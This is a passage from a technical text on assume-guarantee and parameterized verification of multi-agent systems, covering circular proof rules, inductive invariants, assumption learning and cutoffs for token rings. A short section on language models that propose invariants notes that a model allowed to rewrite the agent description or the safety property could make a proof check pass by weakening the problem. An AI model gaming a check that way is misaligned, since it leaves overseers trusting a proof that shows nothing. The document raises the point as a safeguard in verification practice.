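The argument uses safety at the beginning because it needs a first violation. When k = 0, no promise can have failed earlier, so the contradiction depends on the prover having shown that the promises hold in the starting state. The last two lines use the one-step delay. All the promises in Δₘ are known to hold there because they concern only steps before k. If the agent had relied on them at step k itself, they might have failed together with gₘ.

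Rushby checked the two-agent rule with the theorem prover PVS. The final proof was short, but his group's first attempt was long and difficult, and other groups had apparently spent months on similar attempts without success. Namjoshi and Trefler's statement of the general rule is the one to implement, because McMillan's printed theorem attaches the condition about the order to the wrong set, which contradicts his own explanation. Taken literally, the printed theorem would permit the naive rule within a single step. Even with the correct rule, some true conclusions can be proved only by finding stronger promises.

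The circularity is also largely a matter of how the proof is written. Namjoshi and Trefler show how to turn a circular proof into an ordered one. In the two-agent case, M₁ guarantees g₂ ▷ g₁ without assuming anything. M₂ then assumes this conditional promise and guarantees that g₁ and g₂ always hold. The agents still depend on each other, but the proof is no longer circular. Rushby finds a similar chain in the Time-Triggered Architecture itself, where clock synchronization in one round depends on group membership in the round before, which depends on synchronization in the round before that.

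### What a breach does to a loop

In an ordered proof, a breach leaves the guarantees of all earlier agents intact, but a loop has no earlier agents. Suppose each agent in a loop relies on one other agent's past conduct, and one agent breaks its promise at step k. The agent that relies on it directly still has a valid guarantee at step k but loses it at step k + 1, and the next agent round the loop loses its guarantee at step k + 2. In a loop of ten agents, all the guarantees may be gone by step k + 9.

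The guarantees do not come back when the faulty agent recovers, because ▷ requires the assumption to have held at *all* earlier steps. In the register example, suppose a fault writes a single 1 into c, and both agents then go back to copying correctly. One step later, c is 0 and d is 1, and a step after that, c is 1 and d is 0. The 1 keeps moving between the registers forever. Only one breach has occurred, since each later 1 is a correct copy made after the assumption had failed.

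One remedy is to make one agent's guarantee independent of the other agents. For example, a payer that refuses every order above €10,000 guarantees P whatever the planner writes. The planner can then rely on P, and the proof becomes ordered and holds despite any error by the planner.

### When agents move at the same time

Suppose two cars wait at an empty crossing, and each drives in if the crossing was empty one step earlier. Both drive in. Each car uses only past information, but the promise that they are never in the crossing together depends on what both are doing now. Proving that one car keeps this promise therefore requires knowing the other car's current move.

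If both agents rely on each other's current move, the reasoning has the same flaw as the naive rule. If the payer pays whatever the planner orders in the same step, and the planner orders whatever the payer pays, the two amounts only have to be equal, so €50,000 is as acceptable as €8,000. Each agent stays within the limit if the other does, but both can still exceed it.

The ordering ≺ prevents this. Suppose the planner acts first in each step, using only payments from earlier steps. The payer then reads the new order. The payer's proof may use H at the current step, but the planner's proof may use P only at earlier steps. If both fail at the same step, the planner must have failed first, and its contract rules that out.

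*Reactive Modules* (Alur and Henzinger, 1999) builds such an order into a modelling language. Each round consists of smaller turns in which agents update their variables. One variable "awaits" another if its new value may depend on the other's new value from the same round. Two agents may run together only if no chain of awaiting variables leads back to its first variable. Alur and Henzinger prove their circular rule by induction over rounds and over the turns within each round.

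Their check considers only which variables could depend on each other, so it also rejects some harmless systems. In their example, two latches, which are circuits that store a value, feed into each other. A clock lets only one of them pass its input on at any time, so they never depend on each other at the same moment, but the check still rejects the system. Letting each latch read the other's value from the previous round fixes this.

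A Moore machine is a component whose current output depends only on past inputs, while a Mealy machine's output can also depend on the current input. Filippidis (2019) compared designs in which all components are of the same type and have contracts of the same form. Only Moore machines whose contracts refer strictly to the past avoided circular dependence. So without a fixed order among the agents, both the agents and their contracts must include a delay.

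Stop times can give the cars at the crossing an order. In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a car at a stop sign may cross only if every other car at the junction is standing at its entrance and stopped later. Stop times are already fixed when the cars decide, so no car has to know another's current move. If two cars stopped at exactly the same time, neither may go. This is safe but leaves them deadlocked, and the model excludes the case by assumption. Letting a car go when the times are equal would remove the deadlock but allow a collision.

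### Recovering liveness

The stop times can also be used to prove that every car eventually crosses. No particular moment breaks the promise "I will eventually cross", so the proof can't start from a first violation. Instead, each car can promise "if I stop at time t, I will eventually cross", with a proof that relies on the same promise only from cars that stopped before t. If some cars never crossed, one of them would have stopped first. Every car that stopped before it would cross, and those that stopped later would give way, so it would cross too, as long as cars with the right of way actually drive off. For cars that stopped at the same time, identity numbers can supply the order ≺. The proof of progress by Cai and colleagues similarly relies on the car with the most tokens always being able to take its turn.

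McMillan used this idea for a processor that executes instructions out of order. An instruction finishes only after its inputs arrive, and these may be the results of other instructions. The instruction that produces an input always enters the processor at least one time unit before the instruction that needs it. So to prove that the inputs for an instruction that entered at time t will arrive, the prover can assume that all instructions that entered up to t − 1 will finish. McMillan's tool reduced the proof to five checks and completed it in 3.2 seconds on a computer of the time. He too needed a fairness assumption, that the circuits that allocate access do not pass over an instruction forever.

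Amla, Emerson and colleagues (2003), in *Abstract Patterns of Compositional Reasoning*, offer two alternatives. Their basic circular rule is sound if at least one of the two promises is a safety property and the promises don't block the agents from moving. If both are liveness properties, the prover can add a check on one agent. Every trace that this agent allows and that satisfies the safety part of the overall goal must also satisfy either the whole goal or at least one of the two promises. The trace in which the registers stay at 0 forever fails this check, so the rule no longer supports the false conclusion.

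Replacing "eventually" with a deadline is often simpler. In *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues (2015) describe two parts of a chip that exchanged data through two-place queues. The requesting part would not accept another write confirmation until it received the second half of a read. That second half was stuck behind a write confirmation in the responding part's queue. Each part passed its check on the assumption that the other would eventually act, but together they deadlocked.

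The engineers then gave both promises deadlines. When the requesting part's deadline was 8 clock cycles, that part passed its check only if the responding part's deadline was at most 9 cycles, but the responding part passed only if that deadline was at least 12. No deadline satisfied both. Other deadlines for the requesting part gave similar results, so the separate checks no longer missed the deadlock.

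### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer of a circular argument can start by drawing a graph of which promises rely on which. In the graph McMillan's tool uses, an arrow runs from each promise to every promise whose proof uses it, and the arrow is marked if the proof uses that promise only at earlier steps. Every loop must contain at least one marked arrow. The reviewer should then check that the marked delays exist in the real system. If the model gives the payer the previous order but the software gives it the new one, the proof does not apply to the software.

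The graph must include dependence that arises from the wording of the promises, because tools may miss it. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, component A produces a signal f, and component B outputs it as a signal g in the same step. A promises that f is on. B promises that g is on, and that g is never on when f is off. B's two promises together imply that f is on, so A's check passes after the start whatever A does. B's check passes by assuming A's promise. Tools report loops in the wiring, but they did not report this one. A reviewer can detect it by replacing A with a component that behaves arbitrarily. If A's promise still passes, the proof provides no evidence about A.

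The same test can reveal promises that are true only because of an unintended effect of the notation. Agarwal and colleagues report that an expression hardware engineers had used to mean "if a, then eventually b" became true of every trace when the language standard changed in 2009. The engineers' tools typically gave no warning.

The prover must show that each promise holds in the starting state without assuming any promise it has not yet proved there. If agents can restart or join while the others are running, each restart or arrival is a new start for that agent. An agent that restarts without its memory may not know which promises the others are relying on.

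When an ordering decides which agent acts first, all agents must use the same ordering. If two cars' clocks show different times, each car may conclude that it stopped first. *A-DRIVE* lists failures of time synchronization, control, communication and positioning among the causes of deadlock at crossings.

Finally, the reviewer should ask what the checking tool does with a run that cannot continue without violating an assumption. Alur and Henzinger's proof requires that every trace can be extended, but some tools delete those that can't. Agarwal and colleagues describe a sender and a receiver with a queue of eight places. The sender promises never to overfill the queue, and the receiver promises never to remove a packet from an empty one. A four-bit counter records how many packets the queue holds. If a faulty receiver removes a packet when the count is 0, the counter wraps round to 15. The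 count now exceeds eight, so the sender's promise is false at the next step whatever the sender does. A tool that deletes runs without a legal continuation deletes this run and the evidence of the receiver's fault, then reports the receiver's promise as proved. The engineers solved this by having the sender promise instead not to send when the count is eight, which restricts only the sender's own action.

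## Finding an invariant that every step preserves

A circular proof works only if the promises are strong enough to support each other from one step to the next. Some promises are true at every step of every run but still too weak for this, so the prover has to find stronger ones. The same problem arises in any step-by-step proof of safety. Lamport credits a 1975 paper by E. A. Ashcroft with the first practical method for proving the safety of concurrent algorithms this way.

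### Three conditions

An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state. Checking this directly means working out which states are reachable, and for many agents that calculation is too large. An inductive invariant avoids it. It is a condition I on states such that:

1. every starting state satisfies I;
2. from any state that satisfies I, every possible step leads to a state that also satisfies I;
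3. every state that satisfies I is safe.

The first two conditions keep every run inside I, and the third ensures that no run becomes unsafe. The prover therefore checks single steps instead of whole runs.

The second condition applies to every state that satisfies I, including states the system never reaches, so a true invariant can fail it. Suppose the planner sometimes copies the payer's last payment into the slot, and the payer first copies the order into its memory and later pays the copied amount. P, the property that no payment exceeds €10,000, is true in every reachable state. A state in which the last payment was €8,000 and the payer's memory holds €50,000 also satisfies P, but the next step may violate P. The system never reaches this state, but P alone does not exclude it.

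The prover can add the condition that the amount in memory is at most €10,000, but a step can still break the conditions if the slot holds €50,000. Adding H, the property that no order exceeds €10,000, rules out that state. New orders satisfy H because each is either within the limit or a copy of the last payment, which P already limits. Every step preserves the three conditions together, although none of them is preserved by every step on its own.

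Lamport gives an example of proving that a clock displaying hours and minutes also meets the specification of a clock that displays only hours. One description computes the next hour as (hr mod 12) + 1. The other gives 1 if hr is 12, and hr + 1 otherwise. From hr = 25 the first gives 2 and the second gives 26, so the obvious proof, which treats the two formulas as equivalent, is wrong. To repair it, Lamport first proves that hr always lies between 1 and 12, where the formulas agree.

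Each failed check produces a state in I and a step that leads out of I. If the state is reachable, I is not an invariant, and the system may be unsafe. If it is unreachable, the prover should strengthen I to exclude it. Deciding whether the state is reachable can be as hard as the original problem.

### Two jugglers

Namjoshi and Trefler show the same failure in a circular proof. Two agents juggle four tokens. The variables l₁ and r₁ are true when the first agent has a token in its left and right hand, and l₂ and r₂ do the same for the second agent. All four are true at the start. In each step every token moves on by one hand:

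- first agent: l₁ takes the old value of r₂, and r₁ takes the old value of l₁;
- second agent: l₂ takes the old value of r₁, and r₂ takes the old value of l₂.

No hand is ever empty, so only one of the 16 possible states is reachable, and "l₁ and l₂" always holds. But it is not inductive, as this step shows:

| | l₁ | r₁ | l₂ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | true | true | true | false |
| After | false | true | true | true |

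Four states satisfy "l₁ and l₂", and three of them lead to a violation in one step.

The basic circular rule fails for the same reason. Suppose the first agent promises l₁ and the second promises l₂. The agents can't both rely on each other's promises within the same step, so at least one has to prove its promise from earlier steps alone. If the first agent does this, it may assume that l₁ and l₂ held at all earlier steps. But the next value of l₁ depends on r₂, and neither promise covers r₂. Taken alone, the first agent allows a run in which r₂ is always false and l₁ is therefore false after one step. The second agent has the same problem with r₁.

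If the agents also promise r₁ and r₂, both difficulties disappear. All four variables start true. If all four are true at one step, each agent copies only true values, so all four are true at the next. The original promises covered the variables the prover cared about but omitted those each agent reads from the other.

### A stronger circular rule

The rule that Namjoshi and Trefler call C3 provides a place for such extra promises. To show that g₁ and g₂ always hold under an assumption f about the outside world, the prover chooses two auxiliary conditions, h₁ and h₂, and shows:

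{f} M₁ {(h₂ and g₂) ▷ ((if h₂ then g₁) and h₁)}
{f} M₂ {(h₁ and g₁) ▷ ((if h₁ then g₂) and h₂)}

As before, q ▷ p means that p holds at every step for which q held at all earlier steps. At the start there are no earlier steps, so h₁ and h₂ must both hold. Since h₂ holds, the first line gives g₁, and since h₁ holds, the second gives g₂. If all four conditions have held at every step so far, the same argument shows that they hold at the next. Each step proves the auxiliary conditions first and uses them to prove the promises, so the prover does not need to supply a separate order.

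For the jugglers, h₁ is r₁ and h₂ is r₂. If both auxiliary conditions are "true", C3 reduces to the two-agent form of the basic rule.

C3 is complete, meaning that suitable auxiliary conditions exist whenever the conclusion is true. If f contains only variables that the agents share, the auxiliary conditions need only contain shared variables too. In the bank, they can involve the slot and the payments but need not involve the planner's private memory. A maker can therefore publish them without describing how its agent works inside.

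As with the ordered rule, these conditions may be long even though the rule is complete. The completeness proof takes h₁ to be a full description of what M₁ can do to the shared variables, which may be about as complicated as M₁ itself.

A rule can allow auxiliary conditions and still be incomplete. The circular rule in *Conjoining Specifications* also lets the prover choose assumptions, but each must follow from the safety parts of the agents' specifications. Namjoshi and Trefler give an example in which one agent can keep its promise only if a variable y is true infinitely often. The circular rule cannot prove the example's true conclusion because this condition is a liveness property that the safety parts do not imply. C3 can prove the conclusion by using the condition as h₂.

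The version for n agents, C4, gives each agent a promise gᵢ and an auxiliary condition hᵢ. Let h mean that all the auxiliary conditions hold, and let g₍ᵢ₎ mean that all promises except gᵢ hold. For each agent the prover shows:

{f} Mᵢ {(h and g₍ᵢ₎) ▷ ((if h then gᵢ) and hᵢ)}

Twenty jugglers in a ring, each passing tokens to the next, have 2⁴⁰ joint states, about a trillion. C4 needs 20 checks, each depending on only three variables: the juggler's own two hands and the neighbour's hand from which it takes a token.

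A prover can turn a proof with C3 into an ordered one in the same way as a proof with the basic rule. Namjoshi and Trefler also translate in the other direction. If an ordered proof uses an intermediate property H, then h₁ states that the run satisfies H, g₂ states that it satisfies the final goal, and the other two conditions are "true". A prover can therefore show the same things in either style.

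The translation doesn't make the system more robust. In the ordered version, M₁ assumes nothing about M₂, so M₁'s guarantee still holds after a breach by M₂. But that guarantee only covers what M₁ does while M₂ behaves well, so after the breach it no longer implies g₁.

### Maier's theorem

*Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) proves the claim in its title. This does not contradict the completeness of C3, because the two results use the word "complete" differently.

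Maier starts from the naive circular rule. Its premises are that each agent keeps its promise if the other does, and its conclusion is that both promises hold. This rule is unsound, so it needs a side condition to exclude cases where the premises are true but the conclusion is false. Maier calls a rule with such a condition complete if the condition is true whenever the premises and conclusion are true. The rule is compositional if no check involves both agents at once. The side condition may then depend only on the answers to a fixed, finite number of yes-or-no questions, combined in any way, and each question may involve the promises and at most one agent.

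A bank with two approvers shows why no such rule can be both sound and complete. A payment leaves the account only if both approve it. Each approver allows all payments up to €10,000 and, because of a fault, one larger amount. Approver 17 also allows exactly €10,017, approver 23 exactly €10,023, and so on. Each approver keeps P if the other does, since no payment can leave without both. The conclusion is true if the two faults differ, because no payment above €10,000 can then get both approvals, and false if the faults are the same.

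Suppose the side condition uses ten yes-or-no questions about the first approver. There are only 1,024 possible sets of answers, so among 1,025 different approvers, at least two, i and j, have the same answers. The pair (i, j) is safe and the pair (j, j) is not. The side condition can't distinguish these pairs, because the second approver is j in both and the answers about the first are the same. Accepting both pairs would make the rule unsound, and rejecting both would make it incomplete. With more questions, the argument still works but needs more approvers.

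C3 avoids this because the prover may choose h₁ and h₂ after looking at the agents. For approvers 17 and 23, h₁ can be "every payment above €10,000 is exactly €10,017", and h₂ can be the same condition with €10,023. Each approver guarantees its own condition without help, and no payment above €10,000 can satisfy both. These conditions contain the exact amounts, which no fixed list of yes-or-no questions could convey for every possible approver.

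Completeness in Namjoshi and Trefler's sense means that the right promises exist if the conclusion is true. In Maier's sense, all the promises are already given, and the rule must accept them whenever the conclusion is true. Maier calls the first kind backward completeness and concludes that a compositional circular rule with this property must leave the prover some auxiliary conditions to find. Dividing the system makes each check smaller but the search for a proof harder. A rule can be complete in Maier's sense if it gives up compositionality, for example by using the conclusion itself as the side condition, but then the prover has to check the whole system.

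### Shrinking a set until it is stable

For a finite system, a program can find an inductive invariant without guessing. It starts with all safe states and removes every state from which some step leads out of the set. This may leave other states with steps to the removed ones, so the program repeats the removal until nothing changes:

X₀ = all safe states
Xₖ₊₁ = the states in Xₖ from which every step leads into Xₖ

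Every round except the last makes the set smaller, so the procedure must stop. The result is the greatest fixed point, meaning that another round leaves it unchanged and that it contains every other set of safe states that all steps preserve. If it contains all the starting states, it is an inductive invariant. If round k removed a starting state, the system can become unsafe within k steps from that state. Shields use a variant of this calculation that accounts for an agent's choice of actions.

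For the jugglers, X₀ contains the four states that satisfy "l₁ and l₂". The first round removes three of them. The remaining state has all four hands full and leads only to itself, so the procedure stops. This procedure finds the missing conditions r₁ and r₂ automatically.

The greatest fixed point is the largest inductive invariant, and the set of reachable states is the smallest. The prover may use any inductive invariant between them, and will usually want one that is short and easy to divide among the agents. But a larger invariant has an advantage after a breach. The second condition covers every state in I, however the system got there, so a breach that leaves the system inside I does no lasting harm. Suppose the planner writes an order for €50,000 but replaces it with one for €8,000 before the payer reads the slot. The state is back inside the invariant, and if both agents behave correctly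 from then on, the proof applies again. Under ▷ alone, the guarantees would be lost for good. Relying on this recovery requires someone who can see the whole state, including the payer's memory. The jugglers' invariant has only one state, so they cannot recover in this way. If one token falls, the empty place goes round forever.

The calculation works on joint states, so it runs into the state explosion problem. A version that needs less computation shrinks a list of candidate promises instead. The program first deletes every promise that is false at the start. It then assumes that all remaining promises held one step ago, deletes those that the responsible agent cannot guarantee now, and repeats this until there are none left to delete. With m candidates, it needs at most m rounds of deletion. If the remaining promises all hold at one step, they all hold at the next.

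The result depends on which promises are on the list. If the jugglers' list contains l₁, l₂, r₁ and r₂, the program keeps all four. If someone leaves out r₂, the program deletes l₁, which depends on r₂, then r₁, which depends on l₁, and finally l₂, which depends on r₁. It deletes these three promises even though they are true.

### Learning an assumption from counterexamples

Other methods build the assumption from failed proofs. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, automated the ordered rule in this way. In the bank, the payer needs an assumption A about the planner. The program proposes an A and proceeds as follows:

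1. It checks {A} payer {P}. If this fails, A allows too much, and the program uses the counterexample to make A stricter.
2. If the first check passes, it checks {true} planner {A}. If this passes as well, the proof is complete.
3. If the second check fails, the planner can do something that A forbids. The program runs the payer on that behaviour. If the payer overpays, the program has found a real violation. Otherwise A was too strict, and the program relaxes it.

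The proposals come from L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns a finite automaton by testing individual sequences and proposing whole automata for correction. Here, L* tries to learn the weakest assumption, which allows exactly those sequences of shared actions that cannot make the payer violate P. If the smallest automaton for this assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals, so the process always ends. It often ends earlier, because a stricter assumption may already be enough for the given planner.

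In one example, an input component receives data, sends it on and waits for an acknowledgement, while an output component produces output and then acknowledges. Inputs and outputs must alternate. The program's first assumption about the output component fails because it allows an acknowledgement before any output, which lets the input component accept new data too early. The second assumption forbids this, and the proof succeeds. If the output component can also accept several messages in a row, the second assumption is too strict, because it rules out this behaviour even though the input component never sends two messages without waiting. After two more attempts, the program finds an assumption that allows it.

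Cobleigh and colleagues also tested the method on two components of the control software for K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA. Checking the components together required a search of 3,630 states. The learning method never searched more than 464 at once, and it found a real violation using its fourth assumption, which had five states. But it took 8.6 seconds, while the direct check took 0.5 seconds. The memory saved is worth the extra time only when the joint system is too large to search.

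*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2013) explains that the weakest assumption is useful beyond one proof because any environment that satisfies it is safe for the component, and any other environment can lead to a violation. The payer's maker could therefore calculate it without seeing a planner and give it to customers as a test for any planner they want to buy. A learned assumption stricter than this may reject a safe planner.

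When the check finds a real violation, software can also try to change the agent. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues, 2022) alternates between learning an assumption and repairing one of the two programs. In the paper's example, one program reads a password of at least four digits and sends it to another, which doubles it. A password of 2⁶³ causes an overflow, so the method infers that the password must be below 2⁶³ and adds this restriction to the first program. Most of the paper's examples needed two to five rounds. If the original programs are correct, the method is guaranteed to stop and report this, but otherwise it may keep making repairs forever.

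### Searching for two promises at once

In the ordered rule, A has to cover everything the planner could do alongside any other agent. In a circular rule, each promise only has to cover what an agent does while the other keeps its promise, so the promises can be much smaller. They are also harder to find, because changing one may require changing the other.

In *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Abd Elkader (2016) presented what was, to his knowledge, the first fully automatic method for this. It looks for two promises, g₁ and g₂, such that M₁ satisfies g₂ ▷ g₁, M₂ satisfies g₁ ▷ g₂, and the two promises together imply the safety property. Suppose the first check fails because M₁ can perform a sequence σ that g₂ allows, followed by an action a, but g₁ forbids the combined sequence σa. The method can fix this by removing σ from g₂ or adding σa to g₁, and it records these two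 options as a constraint. A SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula, then looks for the pair of promises with the fewest total states that meets all the constraints so far. If a proof exists, the method ends with the smallest pair that works.

Abd Elkader compared this with learning for the ordered rule and limited each run to 1,800 seconds. The table shows five of the 14 cases. Each size is the number of states in the promises or assumption.

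| System | Circular: time | Circular: size | Ordered: time | Ordered: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client–server, 6 clients | 11 s | 9 | 8 s | 256 |
| Client–server, 9 clients | 250 s | 12 | 725 s | 2,816 |
| User interface, 5 event handlers | 34 s | 4 | 33 s | 122 |
| Gas station, 3 customers | 26 s | 6 | stopped | over 351 |
| Rover, 4 users | 1,221 s | 11 | stopped | over 1,210 |

The promises were always much smaller, but this did not always save time. For the user interface, the largest circular check involved about 258,000 states, compared with about 139,000 for the largest ordered check. Abd Elkader divided this system in two using a split that earlier work had chosen to suit the ordered rule, and he suspects that it was a poor choice for the circular one.

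Abd Elkader, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Automated circular assume-guarantee reasoning with N-way decomposition and alphabet refinement*, extended the method to any fixed number of components, so users no longer need to find a good way to divide the system in two. The program starts with only some of the actions that components share and adds others when a counterexample shows that they matter. If two promises share no actions, even indirectly, the program does not use one to prove the other. Checking the whole system at once was still faster for small systems, but it ran out of resources on the largest rover models, where the new method finished in under two minutes.

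### Candidates from language models

A language model can also propose invariants, using clues that the other methods don't use, such as variable names, comments and the prose description of what an agent is for. Nobody has to trust the model, because a separate program checks the three conditions. A wrong proposal fails the check and wastes only some time. The prover can then give the failing step back to the model as a counterexample, much as in L*. Or the model can propose a long list of promises, and the shrinking procedure can delete the ones that fail the check.

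This protection can fail if the model is also allowed to change the description of the agents, the starting states or the safety property. It could then make the check pass by making the problem easier, for example by describing a payer that never pays anyone. The person responsible for the system should therefore set all three beforehand and let the model write only the invariant and the proof steps. Even then, the check can't show whether the description matches the real agents.

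### Lamport's objection

All this effort goes into finding promises that a proof about the whole system would not need in the same form, which is the basis of Lamport's objection to compositional reasoning. A direct proof needs one inductive invariant for the whole system, and the prover checks that each agent's steps preserve it. Lamport argues that dividing the system among agents only rearranges these checks. Even in the best case, the prover carries out the same steps, and usually also has to invent the assumptions and verify the conditions of the composition rule.

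Lamport supports this with two rules of thumb. A proof's length is proportional to the length of the system's description times the length of the invariant, and the invariant's length is proportional to that of the description. Proofs therefore grow with the square of the description's length. He compares an algorithm that takes 50 lines to describe with a protocol for a computer's memory caches that takes 1,900, and expects the second proof to be about 1,500 times as long. He doubts that any theory of composition will change this.

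By the same rules of thumb, dividing 1,900 lines into 19 independent parts of 100 lines would make the total proof 19 times shorter if the invariant could be divided the same way. When agents communicate, however, the invariant usually has to relate the variables of several agents, as it does for the jugglers. Dividing the proof then achieves this saving only if short promises can express those relations.

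Lamport allows two exceptions. The first is when decomposition makes the parts small enough for a model checker, because the computer then does most of the extra work. The automated methods above are examples, and their results fit his view because they helped mainly on systems that were too large to check directly. The second is when people want to use a component in several different systems. He writes that compositional reasoning then "cannot be avoided", though in 1997 he thought this was unlikely to be a practical concern within 15 years.

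Agents from different makers fall under this second exception. A direct proof would be shorter, but it requires a full description that nobody has. A company that builds all its own agents and can read their code should first look for a single invariant of the whole system, and divide the proof only if that invariant is too large to check.

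## Extending the proof to any number of agents

An invariant for 5 agents describes the states of 5 agents, so the old proof does not apply if the company later runs 500. Some failures appear only in larger groups. For example, a four-bit counter of working agents is correct for up to 15 of them. When a sixteenth starts work, the counter wraps round to 0, the same value it has when no agents are working.

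The prover therefore has to consider a family of systems, one for each number of agents n, and determine whether they are all safe.

### Why no algorithm answers the question

If each agent has finitely many states, a model checker can in principle determine whether a system of n agents is safe for any particular n. Checking n = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find a violation if one exists for some n, but it can never confirm that the system is safe for every n. Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no algorithm can confirm this for every family of systems that is safe.

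*Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, describes the usual way to prove such results, which is to build a computer out of agents. The computer is a two-counter machine, which can only raise two counters, lower them and test whether they are zero, but can still carry out any computation. One agent keeps track of the next instruction, and the other n agents together store the two counters. No counter can exceed n within n steps, so n + 1 agents can imitate the machine's first n steps. If the machine halting counts as the violation, the family is safe for every n exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all machines.

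The construction also shows that checking small systems may reveal little about larger ones. If the machine halts after a million steps, every system with fewer than about a million agents is safe, and the larger ones are not. It is still possible to prove that a particular family is safe, but the proof has to use something specific about how the agents are built or connected.

### One token in a ring

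Suppose n agents share a bank account that only one of them may use at a time. They form a ring and pass round a token, and an agent may use the account only while it holds the token. In the model of Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, each step is either an action by one agent alone or a handover, which changes the sender and the receiver together. Let tᵢ be 1 if agent i holds a token and 0 if it does not. Each agent has the same contract:

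- Assumption: no other agent changes tᵢ, except that the previous agent in the ring may set it to 1 by handing over a token it holds.
- Guarantee: agent i uses the account only while tᵢ = 1. It hands over a token only if it holds one, keeps no copy, and gets a token only by receiving it.

The agent needs the assumption because another agent could otherwise set tᵢ to 0 while agent i was using the account.

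These contracts preserve the number of tokens but do not limit it to one, so they do not imply that only one agent uses the account at a time. If agents 1 and 4 in a ring of six both start with a token, both may use the account at once while every agent keeps its contract.

The missing fact concerns the whole ring: exactly one agent starts with a token. With this added, the prover can show that the following is an inductive invariant:

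t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ = 1.

The tᵢ sum to 1 at the start. An agent acting alone changes none of them. In a handover, the sender's value falls from 1 to 0. The receiver's value was 0, because the sum was 1, so it rises to 1 and the sum stays the same. If two agents were using the account at once, both would hold a token and the sum would be at least 2, so this cannot happen, no matter how many agents there are.

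As with the two registers, a single breach can have permanent effects. If someone restores an agent from a backup made while it held the token, there may be two tokens from then on. If an agent crashes and loses the token, the account is safe but no agent can use it. *Token Passing* lists self-stabilizing rings, including one by Edsger Dijkstra, that return to a single token after starting with several. Until only one token remains, two agents may still use the account at the same time.

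### Cutoffs

For some families, a few small systems settle the question for all sizes. A cutoff is a number c such that a property holds for every n if it holds for every n up to c. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi found cutoffs for token rings in 1995. Jacobs and Bloem (2014), in *Parameterized Synthesis*, list them by how many agents the property relates:

| The property concerns | Example | Rings to check |
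|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | Every agent eventually gets the token | up to 2 agents |
| An agent and the next one | The next agent never uses the account while this one does | up to 3 |
| Any two agents | No two agents use the account at once | up to 4 |
| An agent, the next one and any other | No other agent uses the account between their turns | up to 5 |

Four agents are enough for a property of two because the two agents divide the ring into two stretches, and all that matters about each stretch is whether it contains other agents. If it does, the token spends some time there before coming out at the far end, and one agent is enough to produce this effect. A ring of four can have one extra agent in each stretch, and smaller rings cover the cases in which a stretch is empty. If each agent has 50 local states, a ring of four has at most 50⁴, or 6.25 million, joint states, which a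 model checker can handle.

The theorem applies only if all agents run the same program, which must not depend on n. The token must travel in one direction and carry no information, and every agent must eventually pass it on. The property must not involve a step count, because "every agent gets the token within 100 steps" can be true in a ring of four agents and false in a ring of 500. This excludes many deadlines, which are otherwise a convenient substitute for liveness.

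Namjoshi (1998) explains in *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem* that no algorithm can settle the question for all such rings if the token can carry even a single bit. Language models that attach a written note when they hand over a task pass along far more than that. In *Model Checking Parameterised Multi-Token Systems via the Composition Method*, Aminof and Rubin (2016) found an algorithm for several tokens that carry values, but only for agents that satisfy two constraints, one of which is fair token passing.

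Other networks have their own cutoffs. For a property that must hold for every choice of k agents, Aminof and colleagues give a cutoff of 2k for rings. The cutoff is k + 1 for stars, where all agents connect to a central one, and for networks where every agent connects to every other. These results assume that agents cannot choose where the token goes. If they can, the question is undecidable for networks in general. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), Kouvaros and Lomuscio established cutoffs for another class of multi-agent systems, with a group of robots as their example, and added the method to an existing model checker.

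A cutoff can also be too large to use. For agents that may take certain steps only when some other agent is in a given state, Bloem and colleagues report a cutoff equal to an agent's number of local states plus two. If each agent has 50 local states, the prover would have to check systems of up to 52 agents, the largest of which could have up to 50⁵² joint states, or about 10⁸⁸.

### Neighbourhood invariants

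If agents interact only with their neighbours, the prover can look for one condition per agent that mentions only that agent and what it shares with them. Suppose each pair of neighbours in a ring shares a document with a lock. The lock is either free or names one of the two agents. An agent edits its two documents only while both locks name it, and releases them only after it has stopped. It may take a lock only if the lock is free. The condition for agent i is: "if agent i is editing, both its locks name it." The prover checks three things:

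1. The condition holds at the start, when nobody is editing.
2. Agent i's own steps preserve it, because the agent takes both locks before it edits and keeps them until it stops.
3. The neighbours' steps preserve it, because a neighbour cannot take or release a lock that names agent i.

Together, these conditions form an inductive invariant of the whole ring. Two neighbours can never edit at the same time, because only one of them can hold the lock between them. The third check is Owicki and Gries's interference check, limited to neighbours. Namjoshi (2013), in *Model Checking in Bits and Pieces*, calls such an invariant "split". It proves only safety and doesn't rule out deadlock. If every agent takes its left lock first, they may all wait forever for the right one.

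All agents in a ring of identical agents have the same kind of neighbourhood, so checking one of them covers rings of any size. For agents with a fixed, finite set of local states, a program can find the strongest set of neighbourhood conditions in time polynomial in the number of those states. This works even for rings in which the general question is undecidable. *Symmetry Reduction for the Local Mu-Calculus* (2019) extends the idea to networks where checking a few representative agents covers all the others. *Compositional Analysis of Parametric Cooperative Cyber-Physical Systems* applies it to agents that move continuously, such as vehicles.

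However, a negative answer shows only that no proof of this form exists. The token ring is safe but has no such proof if each agent's condition can mention only the tokens held by that agent and its two neighbours. In a ring of six with tokens at agents 1 and 4, each agent sees exactly one token, either its own or a neighbour's, as it sometimes does in a ring with a single token. Any neighbourhood conditions that hold throughout the safe ring therefore also allow this two-token state. Agent 1's token can then move to agent 3, next to the token at agent 4, so the conditions cannot even exclude tokens at two adjacent agents.

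The prover can repair this by adding a variable that names the current holder and giving agent i the condition "tᵢ = 1 exactly if the holder is i". Two agents cannot both satisfy tᵢ = 1, because the variable names only one holder. But the variable concerns every agent in the ring and has n possible values, so the proof is no longer local.

### Invariants with quantifiers

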